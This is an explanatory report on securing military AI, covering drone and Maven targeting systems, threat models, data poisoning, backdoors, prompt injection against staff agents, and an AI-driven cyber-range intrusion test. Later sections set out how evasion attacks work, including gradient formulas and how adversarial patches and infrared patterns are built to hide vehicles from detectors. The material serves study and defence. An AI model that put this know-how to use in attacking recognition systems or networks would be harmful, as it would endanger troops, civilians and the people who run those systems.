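# Security and adversarial robustness requirements in military AI

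## What military AI is and what it means to secure it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and that armed forces use to recognise objects, sort intelligence, plan operations and do office work. Most of it is narrow. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists computer vision that finds targets, navigation for uncrewed vehicles, programs that combine readings from several sensors, aids that suggest tactics or supply decisions, and language software for intelligence analysis. General-purpose chatbots, which very large numbers of US military staff now use, are not on that list but are also military AI.

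Securing military AI means protecting it from anyone who wants it to fail, leak its secrets or mislead its owner. Ordinary computer security provides part of this protection, since AI runs on networks and servers like any other program. But an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data, which outsiders can sometimes influence, and an enemy can change what a camera picks up without touching the computer.

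### Recognition, decision support and staff work

A recognition model takes in a camera image, a radar return or a sound and predicts what is there. The best-known case is the drones used in Ukraine. A pilot steers a small attack drone by its video feed, and jamming can cut the radio link just before the drone arrives. Ukrainian firms therefore sell add-on modules, each a small chip with software and sometimes a camera, that steer the drone over the last stretch. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that such systems at first recognised targets at about 300 metres and later at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. It puts the success rate of self-navigating drones at 70 to 80 percent, against 10 to 20 percent for manually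 controlled ones. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so these figures are better read as estimates from users and sellers than as trial results.

Recognition by drones can mean two different tasks. In the simpler one, which the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* calls machine vision, the drone stores an image of a target and stays locked on to it even if it moves. Automatic target recognition is harder because the software has to work out for itself that a shape in the video is a tank. Long-range drones also use their cameras to find their position when satellite navigation is unreliable, by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite pictures, and they analyse live video as they close in, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating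 AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia flies AI-powered drones too, and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

Decision-support systems are used further back, in headquarters, where they combine many streams of data to help people choose what to do. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). In the sequence described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The user picks one. The software then proposes and ranks the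 weapons available for the strike, with figures for time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The ranking covers weapons, not targets, which a person still selects in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed the system data from 179 sources.

Militaries are drawn to AI for its speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, and the department's chief AI officer credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. At that pace, analysts have little time to catch false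 detections.

Staff work is the newest field and has the most users. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that now offers the commercial language models Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to officials, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million did so almost daily. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure, so officials are apparently counting different things. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

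Many of these people have gone beyond asking questions and built agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* invited everyone in the department to build one without writing code, for instance to produce after-action reports or analyse financial data. Breaking Defense (2026) counted over 103,000 agents within five weeks and 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person's use of one agent. That averages fewer than 11 sessions per agent, and since popular agents account for thousands of sessions each, many of the others must have had almost no use.

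These categories overlap in practice. Maven contains vision models, a ranking algorithm and, more recently, language models that answer questions about uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A weakness in any of these parts can affect the information that reaches the person who orders a strike.

### Training, inference and model weights

A model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A program gives the model an example, such as an aerial photograph that a person has labelled "tank", compares the model's answer with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. It repeats this with many examples until the answers are good enough. A language model trains on text, and in the first and longest phase of training, the label is the next word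 in the text.

Inference means running the trained model on new input, normally with its weights fixed. A drone runs its model on an onboard chip, while a chatbot's model runs in a data centre that may be thousands of kilometres from the user.

No one writes down the rule a model uses to recognize a tank. What the model has learned is spread across its weights, and Browne and Bailey note that tracing how a given input leads to a given output can be practically impossible. An inspector therefore cannot read through a model as a programmer reads through code and confirm that it contains nothing harmful. The weights are also stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run and study the model for as long as they like, without gathering the data or doing the computing needed to train it.

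Vision systems often learn from datasets built for one task, and language models from web text, books and code. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms prefer small models and small datasets because the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The firms gather images from their own operations at the front and from social media, and the defence ministry lets some of them train on selected military data inside a protected environment. The Pentagon also needs secure computing, on a larger scale, because it cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. One of its officials told Harper that secure computing capacity was among its biggest challenges.

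### Reliability, robustness, adversarial robustness and security

Officials and vendors use several terms with different meanings to say that an AI system works. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the US military and intelligence agencies, defines three of them.

The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside those the designers intended. AI security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. Confidentiality means keeping data and weights from people who should not have them, integrity means keeping anyone from altering them, and availability means the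 system runs when its users need it. The protection must cover what the White House calls the AI technology stack, which includes chips, servers, data pipelines, models and applications.

The memorandum mentions adversarial attacks but does not define adversarial robustness. In a civilian paper, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to determine what a robustness audit should cover. They divide robustness by the source of the problem. Adversarial robustness concerns "deliberate attempts to cause incorrect or otherwise undesired system behaviour", while non-adversarial robustness concerns changes that happen by themselves, such as blur, poor light, a worn sensor, or a place that looks different from the training pictures.

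The division reflects a difference in what testers have to measure. Because weather is not aimed at a model's weak spots, average accuracy over many foggy pictures is a fair guide to accuracy on the next foggy day. An enemy searches for those weak spots. Suppose a model is right on 99 of 100 random pictures. An opponent who finds what causes the one error, and can reproduce it on every vehicle in a battalion, can make the model wrong nearly every time. The average is a poor guide against such an opponent, so testers need to measure the worst result the opponent can cause with the means at hand.

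A hypothetical drone model for recognising armoured vehicles illustrates all four properties. Its training pictures come mostly from desert, and the army's specification requires it to work in clear air and in fog.

- Fog comes down and the model misses a tank. The specification covered fog, so this is a failure of reliability.
- The army moves to a jungle region that nobody planned for, and accuracy drops. The model lacked robustness.
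- The enemy paints a plywood shape so that the model takes it for a tank, and the drone spends its warhead on wood. That is a failure of adversarial robustness.
- A spy copies the weights from a contractor's server. The drone flies as well as it did the day before, and every accuracy test still comes out the same, yet AI security has failed.

The line between the first two depends on what the specification covers. If it had left out fog, the same missed tank would count as a robustness failure, and Owotogbe and colleagues class fog among the conditions that robustness tests explore. The last two are also connected, because a thief who can study the weights is much better placed to design the next decoy.

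Success on one of these counts is poor evidence of success on another. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that a model that copes with one kind of change may fail under a different kind. They also warn against testing the model alone, since failures can come from interactions between the model, its data feeds and the surrounding software. This seriously limits what such tests can show about a system like Maven, which has well over a hundred feeds.

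### Threat models

"Secure" and "robust" have a definite meaning only once the attacker is specified. A threat model states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Owotogbe and colleagues include only knowledge and possible actions. Military threat models should also include the attacker's aim, because an enemy who wants one tank overlooked will attack the same AI model differently from one who wants a drone to hit the wrong building.

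Attackers vary in how much they know about a system. A person with black-box access can send it inputs and observe the outputs, while a person with white-box access can also inspect the weights and intermediate calculations. The paper uses these terms for auditors, but they apply equally well to attackers.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a military model. A tank crew using paint and netting to hide from a drone knows nothing about the drone's model and controls only the look of its own vehicle. It lacks even proper black-box access, since it rarely learns whether the disguise fooled the drone's software. An engineer with a captured drone has much more access. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to the Ukrainian forces, examining an intercepted Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own and could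 not be jammed because it sent and received no signals. Such captures are routine in a drone war. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks, and that Ukrainian developers encrypt the onboard software to make it harder to copy. It seems prudent to assume that the enemy will eventually hold a copy of any model that flies on an expendable drone. A staff agent on an office network requires a third threat model, in which the attacker may never gain access to the weights and needs only to place a document where the agent will read it.

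A usable claim includes these assumptions. "Robust against camouflage" means very little. A tester can check "finds at least nine tanks in ten at one kilometre when the crew may repaint the vehicle but has no copy of the model". A commander can also use that claim to decide when to stop relying on the system, which is once a working drone comes down behind enemy lines, because the enemy may then have a copy of the model.

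### Where attacks enter

An adversarial attack is any deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave wrongly by manipulating its inputs, training data or components. Theft is a related threat that attacks confidentiality. The table groups the main attacks by the stage of a system's life at which the attacker gains access.

| Stage | What happens | Main attacks | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
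| Data collection | Developers gather and label images, signals or text | Data poisoning: planting harmful examples in the data from which a model learns | A way to place material where developers look for it |
| Training | Computers set the weights | A backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Influence over the data, the training code or a ready-made model on which developers build |
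| Delivery | Suppliers ship weights, software and chips to the forces | Tampering with a component; theft of the weights | Access to a supplier, a server or a shipment |
| Use | The finished model handles live inputs | Evasion: changing what the model takes in so that it misjudges. Prompt injection: text that a language model treats as an instruction. Theft by capture, or by distillation, which means training a copy on the model's answers | Control over something the sensor or the agent will take in; a captured device; or the ability to send many queries |
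| Updating | Developers retrain on fresh data and send out new versions | Poisoning through field data; a tampered update | Influence over what fielded systems record, or access to the update channel |

The last row leads back to the first, and in wartime this happens quickly. According to CSIS, Ukrainian recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data because the enemy keeps getting better at avoiding detection. Some of the new images will show vehicles the enemy has painted or built to deceive, so an enemy that fools the current model also influences the data used to train the next one. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that a change in the model, the incoming data or the conditions of use can make earlier test results unrepresentative. A drone model that is retrained every few weeks changes in all three respects.

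## Why armed forces are pushed toward secure AI

Retesting a drone model every few weeks takes time and money, and an armed force will spend them only if it expects the harm from an insecure model to be greater. Several pressures increase that expected harm. Armed forces now depend on AI in operations, and their enemies have a motive to attack it and increasingly cheap ways to do so. Much of the software is commercial, so rivals can buy and study it too. Many units run copies of the same model, so they share its flaws. Commanders may also stop using a tool they do not trust. Some of these pressures are weaker than they first look, and dependence can also make an insecure system harder to give up.

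### Dependence: Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The best public evidence of dependence on AI comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Articles about military AI often cite 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days, but these are official counts of what US forces hit and do not measure what AI contributed.

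General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first figure at a Pentagon news conference. The Sentinel reports that he also called the opening wave the culmination of "months and in some cases years" of planning against that set of targets. The Washington Post reported the link to AI. In the part of its report reprinted in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), three people familiar with the Maven Smart System said it provided real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority. These functions go beyond the ranking of weapons shown in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. Maven's language model at the time was Anthropic's Claude. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, which summarizes the Post's report, says Maven and Claude suggested "hundreds" of targets during planning.

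The reported number grew as people repeated it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Post for the claim that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. But a source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports and that people still directed the targeting. The safest reading is that US forces struck over 1,000 targets, that AI helped to find and prioritise some of them, and that nobody outside the government knows how many it helped with.

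The second figure is better sourced. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists more than 13,000 targets struck, which matches the count later given by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Some articles misreported this as 13,000 strikes, but one target can be struck several times. The average of about 340 targets a day fits the steady pace of 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

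Usage figures are better evidence of dependence than target counts. According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, classified use of Maven rose 89 percent in one month during the campaign. Peak daily traffic through its language models, measured in tokens (word fragments), rose about 45-fold. By September, every US combatant command used Maven, and it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Staff who lose Maven for a day may therefore have no older system to go back to.

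A contract dispute showed how hard it is to remove a component that a force depends on. Just before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using it in the campaign anyway. Olson (2026) wrote in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. In remarks quoted by CSIS, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily connect another model to its classified networks. If the problem had been a backdoor instead of a contract, commanders would have faced the same delay, with a compromised model running in the middle of a war. Such dependence makes it more valuable to secure a model before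 fielding it, and makes people reluctant to act on problems discovered afterward.

Dependence on AI is uneven, though. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that less than half of the department's employees used AI and that the quality of the resulting work was unclear. More have tried it since, but office staff who lose access to a chatbot can still write memos themselves. The case for expensive protection is strongest in targeting, where bad information can get people killed. On the first day of the same war, a strike hit a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base and killed at least 175 people, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. That was apparently an ordinary error, and public accounts do not establish whether AI played a part. An enemy able to plant false information in the same data could try to cause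 such a strike on purpose.

### The falling cost of attack

A state that has just had thousands of targets struck in an AI-assisted campaign has an obvious motive to attack the AI. Its ability to do so is harder to judge, because countries seldom publish their capabilities. Tests of commercial AI models give some indication of what is possible, at least for attacks on computer networks.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or programs practise attacks. This one imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Designers of earlier ranges left a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra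 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed, 11 and 12 respectively. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed each time.

The costs were small. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures for a successful run:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
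|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Designing, building and securing the range had taken the institute five months.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the others: no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than the testers intended. The models had no login details or internet connection, but they in effect started as intruders already inside the network.

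Armed forces keep their secret networks separate from the internet, so for military purposes the most important step in an attack, and much of the difficulty, is getting in. Zero Energy did not test that step. The simulated company also looks more like a defence contractor than a command headquarters. But contractors hold training data, software and model weights, and a spy who can break into one for a few hundred dollars can afford to try hundreds. The result is therefore relevant to theft and tampering, but has little to do with whether physical decoys such as painted plywood fool a drone.

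A hostile state also cannot rent these models in the form that the AI Security Institute tested, because OpenAI restricts the more permissive version to approved security users. It would have to defeat the safeguards, steal the weights or wait for models that anyone can download to catch up. That wait may be short, since downloadable models trailed the best ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and the institute later measured narrower gaps. The institute cautioned, however, that these gaps do not show how soon downloadable models will match the latest advances.

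In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Two months earlier, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had reported that nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record pace of software repairs. The centre attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Basic security therefore still stops many attacks on most networks, but AI gives defenders less time to get it right.

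### Models that rivals can also buy

A foreign intelligence service can open an account on the public version of any commercial chatbot on GenAI.mil, through a front company or a reseller if necessary. It can then try thousands of hostile documents on that version and keep the few that work for use against a military office. Someone building a decoy to fool a secret military vision model can't test it on the model first.

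Practicing on the public product helps an attacker more when that product closely matches the military one. The military version may run with different instructions, safeguards and tools, and on a classified network the attacker will probably never learn whether the document worked. Because the vendor keeps the weights, a paying customer has only black-box access to a system closely related to the target, which is useful but much less so than a stolen copy.

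Selling a model widely also has a benefit, because other customers and outside researchers find flaws that the vendor can then repair for everyone. A bespoke model used by a few hundred analysts gets far less scrutiny. So a ministry can reasonably buy commercial models, but it should test the version it runs, with its own tools and data attached. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved vendor of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. This reduced its reliance on Anthropic but gave it many more configurations to test, and Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

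The companies that supply AI to armed forces also make the attacker's tools. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to the Pentagon and built both models that beat Zero Energy. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael, who is responsible for the Pentagon's technology, called such products a category of "cyber weapons".

### One flaw in every copy

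If one copy of a model misjudges a picture, every other copy that receives the same picture makes the same mistake, whereas soldiers who misjudge a shape in the fog make different mistakes.

Suppose that a command's recognition model makes 1,000 recommendations a day and that 2 percent are wrong at random. That gives 20 errors, scattered over the map and over types of object. Chance alone would keep the daily number between about 11 and 29 on most days, and planners can allow for that. Now suppose that the enemy finds a deception that it can apply to 30 percent of the objects, and that works 80 percent of the time:

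1,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 240 errors

Under attack, the model makes twelve times as many errors, and the enemy chooses which ones. It can hide its missile launchers from the model while leaving its lorries recognisable. It can also save the deception for the morning of an offensive, in which case every accuracy report before then will show 98 percent.

The result depends on the two invented percentages. Evidence on how often physical deception works outside the laboratory is mixed, and crews may not manage to treat 30 percent of their vehicles. But at 30 percent coverage, even a deception that works one time in fifteen causes 20 errors. That is as many as occur by chance, and these errors occur where they help the enemy.

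Adding a second copy of a model does not catch its errors, because the copy makes the same ones. If two different models each err on 2 percent of objects, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same object only once in 2,500 cases. Splitting the work equally among four different models would cut the 240 errors to 60, provided that the deception worked on only one of them. Models trained on similar pictures may share the weakness, so a force has to test that assumption before relying on it.

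Standardising on one model makes repair easier, because one corrected version fixes every copy. That advantage depends on the force's ability to notice the deception and send out an update. The same issue arises at a larger scale with Maven. In the old process, as Stanley described it, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The work was slow, but a person looked at the data at each transfer and might have caught an oddity.

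### Commanders and trust

Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and they bypass it in the field. If they are right, a force that wants its operators to use its AI has a self-interested reason to secure it.

The campaign against Iran has so far given this argument little support. Use of Maven soared while the Pentagon said almost nothing in public about its error rate. Kane and Chaudhry themselves warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, and expect fluent text with precise coordinates to make it worse. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, describes a similar danger as the tools become routine and speed displaces human consideration. Soldiers under time pressure seem likely to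 trust a fast tool until they see it fail.

The pressure could become severe after a visible failure. An officer who finds 240 false detections in one day will also doubt the other 760 recommendations, even though most are sound. The enemy has then put the whole system out of use by deceiving part of it, and a credible rumour of a deception might have some of the same effect. Insecurity therefore does real harm by causing distrust, but the distrust develops too late to make anyone secure a system in advance.

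### What delay costs

Waiting for more secure AI also slows armed forces in combat. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in remarks quoted by DefenseScoop that AI tools can turn hours or days of work "into seconds". A headquarters that waits six months for a safer version works at the old speed until then, and its own troops may die because of the delay.

At the midpoints of the ranges reported from Ukraine, about 75 of every 100 self-navigating drones succeed, compared with 15 of every 100 flown by hand. A unit that launches 1,000 drones a month would therefore lose about 600 successes if a security review delayed its switch to self-navigating drones by a month. Enemy deception would have to prevent four in five of the AI drones' successes to make them no better than drones flown by hand. So fielding a model with known weaknesses can be the sensible choice.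 The calculation changes if deception can turn drones on friendly troops or civilians, because that is far worse than missing a target.

Reviews can make a model easier to fool by delaying updates. If the enemy changes its camouflage every four weeks and each model update spends two weeks in review, the drones fly at least half the time with a model that wasn't trained on the current camouflage. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy goes to the other extreme and calls for new frontier models to be in use within 30 days of release.

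Attacks are also hard for budget-holders to see. A tank hidden from a detection system does not appear in its log, and a drone strike on a decoy may be recorded as a success. A model still works for its owner after its weights are stolen. Successful security spending produces nothing to show a finance committee, whereas a shortage of computing power brings complaints the same day. After the Iran campaign, Stanley was more worried that computing capacity would not keep up with demand, saying, "My biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point".

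### How a race raises the risk each side accepts

A rival makes delay more harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country can either check its new system properly or rush it into service. If it rushes, it gains 2 points from earlier use but loses an expected 5 points from enemy attacks on the system. A country with no rival would check, because rushing leaves it 3 points worse off. Now suppose a rival has the same choice, and whichever country is ahead gains 4 points while the other loses 4. The table shows the first country's score.

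| | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country checks | 0 | −4 |
| Country rushes | +1 | −3 |

The country scores 1 point more by rushing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both rush and each scores −3. If both had checked, each would have scored 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to check would help both countries, but neither can easily see whether the other has kept it.

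In general, a country that isn't in a race rushes if the benefit of early use exceeds the expected loss. A race adds the value of the lead to that benefit, so it changes the decision only when the expected loss is more than the benefit alone but less than the benefit plus the value of the lead. In this example, the loss is 5, the benefit alone is 2, and the benefit plus the value of the lead is 6.

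The argument fails if being first is worth little. Kane and Chaudhry hold that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. If the lead is worth 2 points instead of 4, both countries check. The argument also fails if the expected loss is large enough. In war, the rival is usually also the attacker, so a country that rushes gives its opponent a weakness to exploit. Cheaper attacks increase the expected loss, and if it reaches 7 points, both countries again check. The argument also doesn't apply where security work causes no delay, for instance because testers work alongside developers from the start.

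People sometimes blame a race for risks that a country would take anyway. The Ukrainian drone unit gains so much from early use that it would rush even without a rival developer. An official who cannot see attacks may also rush, but because they underestimate the loss. If they count only 1 of the 5 points of expected loss, rushing appears to gain a point even without a race. Measuring the loss might change that decision, but an agreement with a rival would not.

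## Fooling target-recognition systems, and defending them

The harm to a force from rushing a recognition model into service depends partly on how easily an enemy can fool the model. This is easy to do inside a computer, and researchers have known how for more than a decade. Outdoors, a printed pattern on a vehicle can fool the model on a drone overhead some of the time, mostly at short range. Defences help, some of them a good deal, but each works against a narrower set of attacks than its name suggests.

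### How an attacker finds the harmful change

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for the change to the input that does the most damage within some limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is the picture, written as a list of pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, and y is the right answer, such as "tank". The model is f, and δ is the list of changes to the pixels. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. ε limits how much each pixel can change. If ε is 0.01, no pixel changes by more than about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture, and a person sees no difference.

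Trying every possible change would take too long, so the attacker computes a gradient, which lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Developers use much the same calculation in training to adjust the model's weights and lower the loss.

The quickest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient once:

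x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient)

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up where its entry in the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

A very simple model shows why such small shifts matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. Each shift lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and there are 10,000 of them:

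10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

A tank's score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the model no longer detects it. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as much, because most of the increases and decreases cancel.

Real networks are not simple sums, although over very small changes many of them behave almost like one. Further out, the gradient itself changes as the picture changes. The repeated method, known as projected gradient descent, allows for this by taking small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each:

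next x = clip(current x + α × sign(gradient at current x))

"Clip" moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.002, an attacker might take 20 steps. This takes 20 times as much computing as the one-step method, but the attacker usually finds a more damaging change.

Both methods need the model's weights. An attacker who lacks them can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the attack transfers to the real one. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much less effective attacks become as the attacker has less information. They used the one-step method against a small network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes with 73 percent accuracy.

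| What the attacker had | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew nothing about the model left it nearly useless, given that guessing would score 10 percent. Keeping the model secret improved its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points. The test overstates the attacker's abilities, though, because it allowed changes to every pixel, and the researchers suspected that the photographs were so alike that any substitute model would resemble the original. Stealing the weights makes evasion easier, but a force cannot assume that an enemy without them is harmless.

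### Printed patterns

The practical way to fool a drone's target-recognition system is to change the scene in front of its camera, because an enemy can rarely reach the pixels inside. An enemy who had broken into the network that carries the images could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels. One way to change the scene is to add a patch, a printed or painted pattern that covers only part of the target but can be as bright and strange as the attacker likes.

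To make an adversarial patch, an attacker pastes a random pattern onto many pictures of the target and runs the detector on them. The detector gives each object it finds an objectness score between 0 and 1, and usually ignores anything below 0.5. The attacker then uses the gradient to adjust the pattern so that the scores fall, and repeats this thousands of times. Two penalties keep the pattern usable outdoors. One discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the other discourages sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur away.

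The pattern also has to work from different angles and distances and in different light. So in each round the program randomly rotates, resizes, brightens or darkens the patch before pasting it on, and the attacker minimises the average score over all these views. This method is called expectation over transformation. The resulting pattern is rarely the best one for any single view.

In an early Dutch military study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to hide aircraft in satellite and aerial pictures. They trained patches on 2,200 images and tested them on 850 others against YOLOv2, an object detector from a widely used family. They measured average precision, which is 100 percent when a detector finds every aircraft without false alarms. Covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to find, so they compared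 the patches with random coloured noise covering the same area.

A patch one-tenth the width and height of the box around the aircraft lowered average precision to 37.8 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for noise of the same size. Doubling the patch's width and height lowered it to 5.6 percent, but noise of that size alone lowered it to 52.3 percent. The large patch was much less effective when laid beside the aircraft (83.3 percent), and duller colours also made the attack much less effective. One pattern worked for different types of aircraft. The researchers never printed it, so these results show what is possible if the camera sees the pattern exactly as designed.

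*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of printed patches on real cars. The Australian team put A0 sheets of patterned paper on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector and had designed each patch using hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where it was tested. The detector's objectness scores fell by about 25 to 80 percent.

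Much of that wide range came from conditions that an attacker would struggle to control. A white car standing in the sun kept 29 percent of its score in the street and 75 percent in the car park. The team also tried putting patterned strips on the ground around a car, so that the owner would not have to cover it. In simulation, the strips lowered scores by 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for the roof patches. Outdoors, the strips did worse than the patches, and the white car kept three-quarters of its score. Simulation can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order.

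### RAND's doubts

The RAND study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects were less of a risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied. Its main evidence was a desert experiment in which Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep, drove it around and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of three detection models. On a computer, the patches cut detection almost to zero. In the drone footage, they still interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

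The researchers argued from this that hiding something from an aircraft at 25,000 feet and up to 250 kilometres away might take a patch the size of a football field. An enemy could lay such a patch around a fixed site but could not carry it on a vehicle. The enemy also cannot choose the angle or zoom of the camera overhead. The Australian team had avoided this problem by photographing the scene beforehand from the position the "enemy" camera would occupy.

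Another of their arguments is weaker. If a patch works in 99 percent of video frames, then at 30 frames a second the model would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they argue is enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as the researchers acknowledge in a note. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. A vehicle is more likely to disappear for a long stretch and reappear when it turns or the light changes. That still helps the defender, though much less than a sighting every 3.3 seconds.

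### What has changed since 2022

The most relevant new test comes from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, a research institute of China's armed forces. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to fool drones that carry both an ordinary camera and an infrared one. The RAND team had expected such combinations to defeat patches, because in 2022 each attack worked on only one kind of sensor.

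The Chinese method relies on dark colours absorbing more sunlight than light ones, so a patterned board lying in the sun appears to an infrared camera as a pattern of warm and cool areas. The researchers photographed printed colour samples with visible-light and infrared cameras, trained a small network to predict the infrared brightness of each colour, and then searched for a single pattern that lowers the detector's confidence in both types of image. On stored images, the pattern hid between 57 and 75 percent of the vehicles that four detectors had previously found, while single-colour boards hid fewer than 11 percent.

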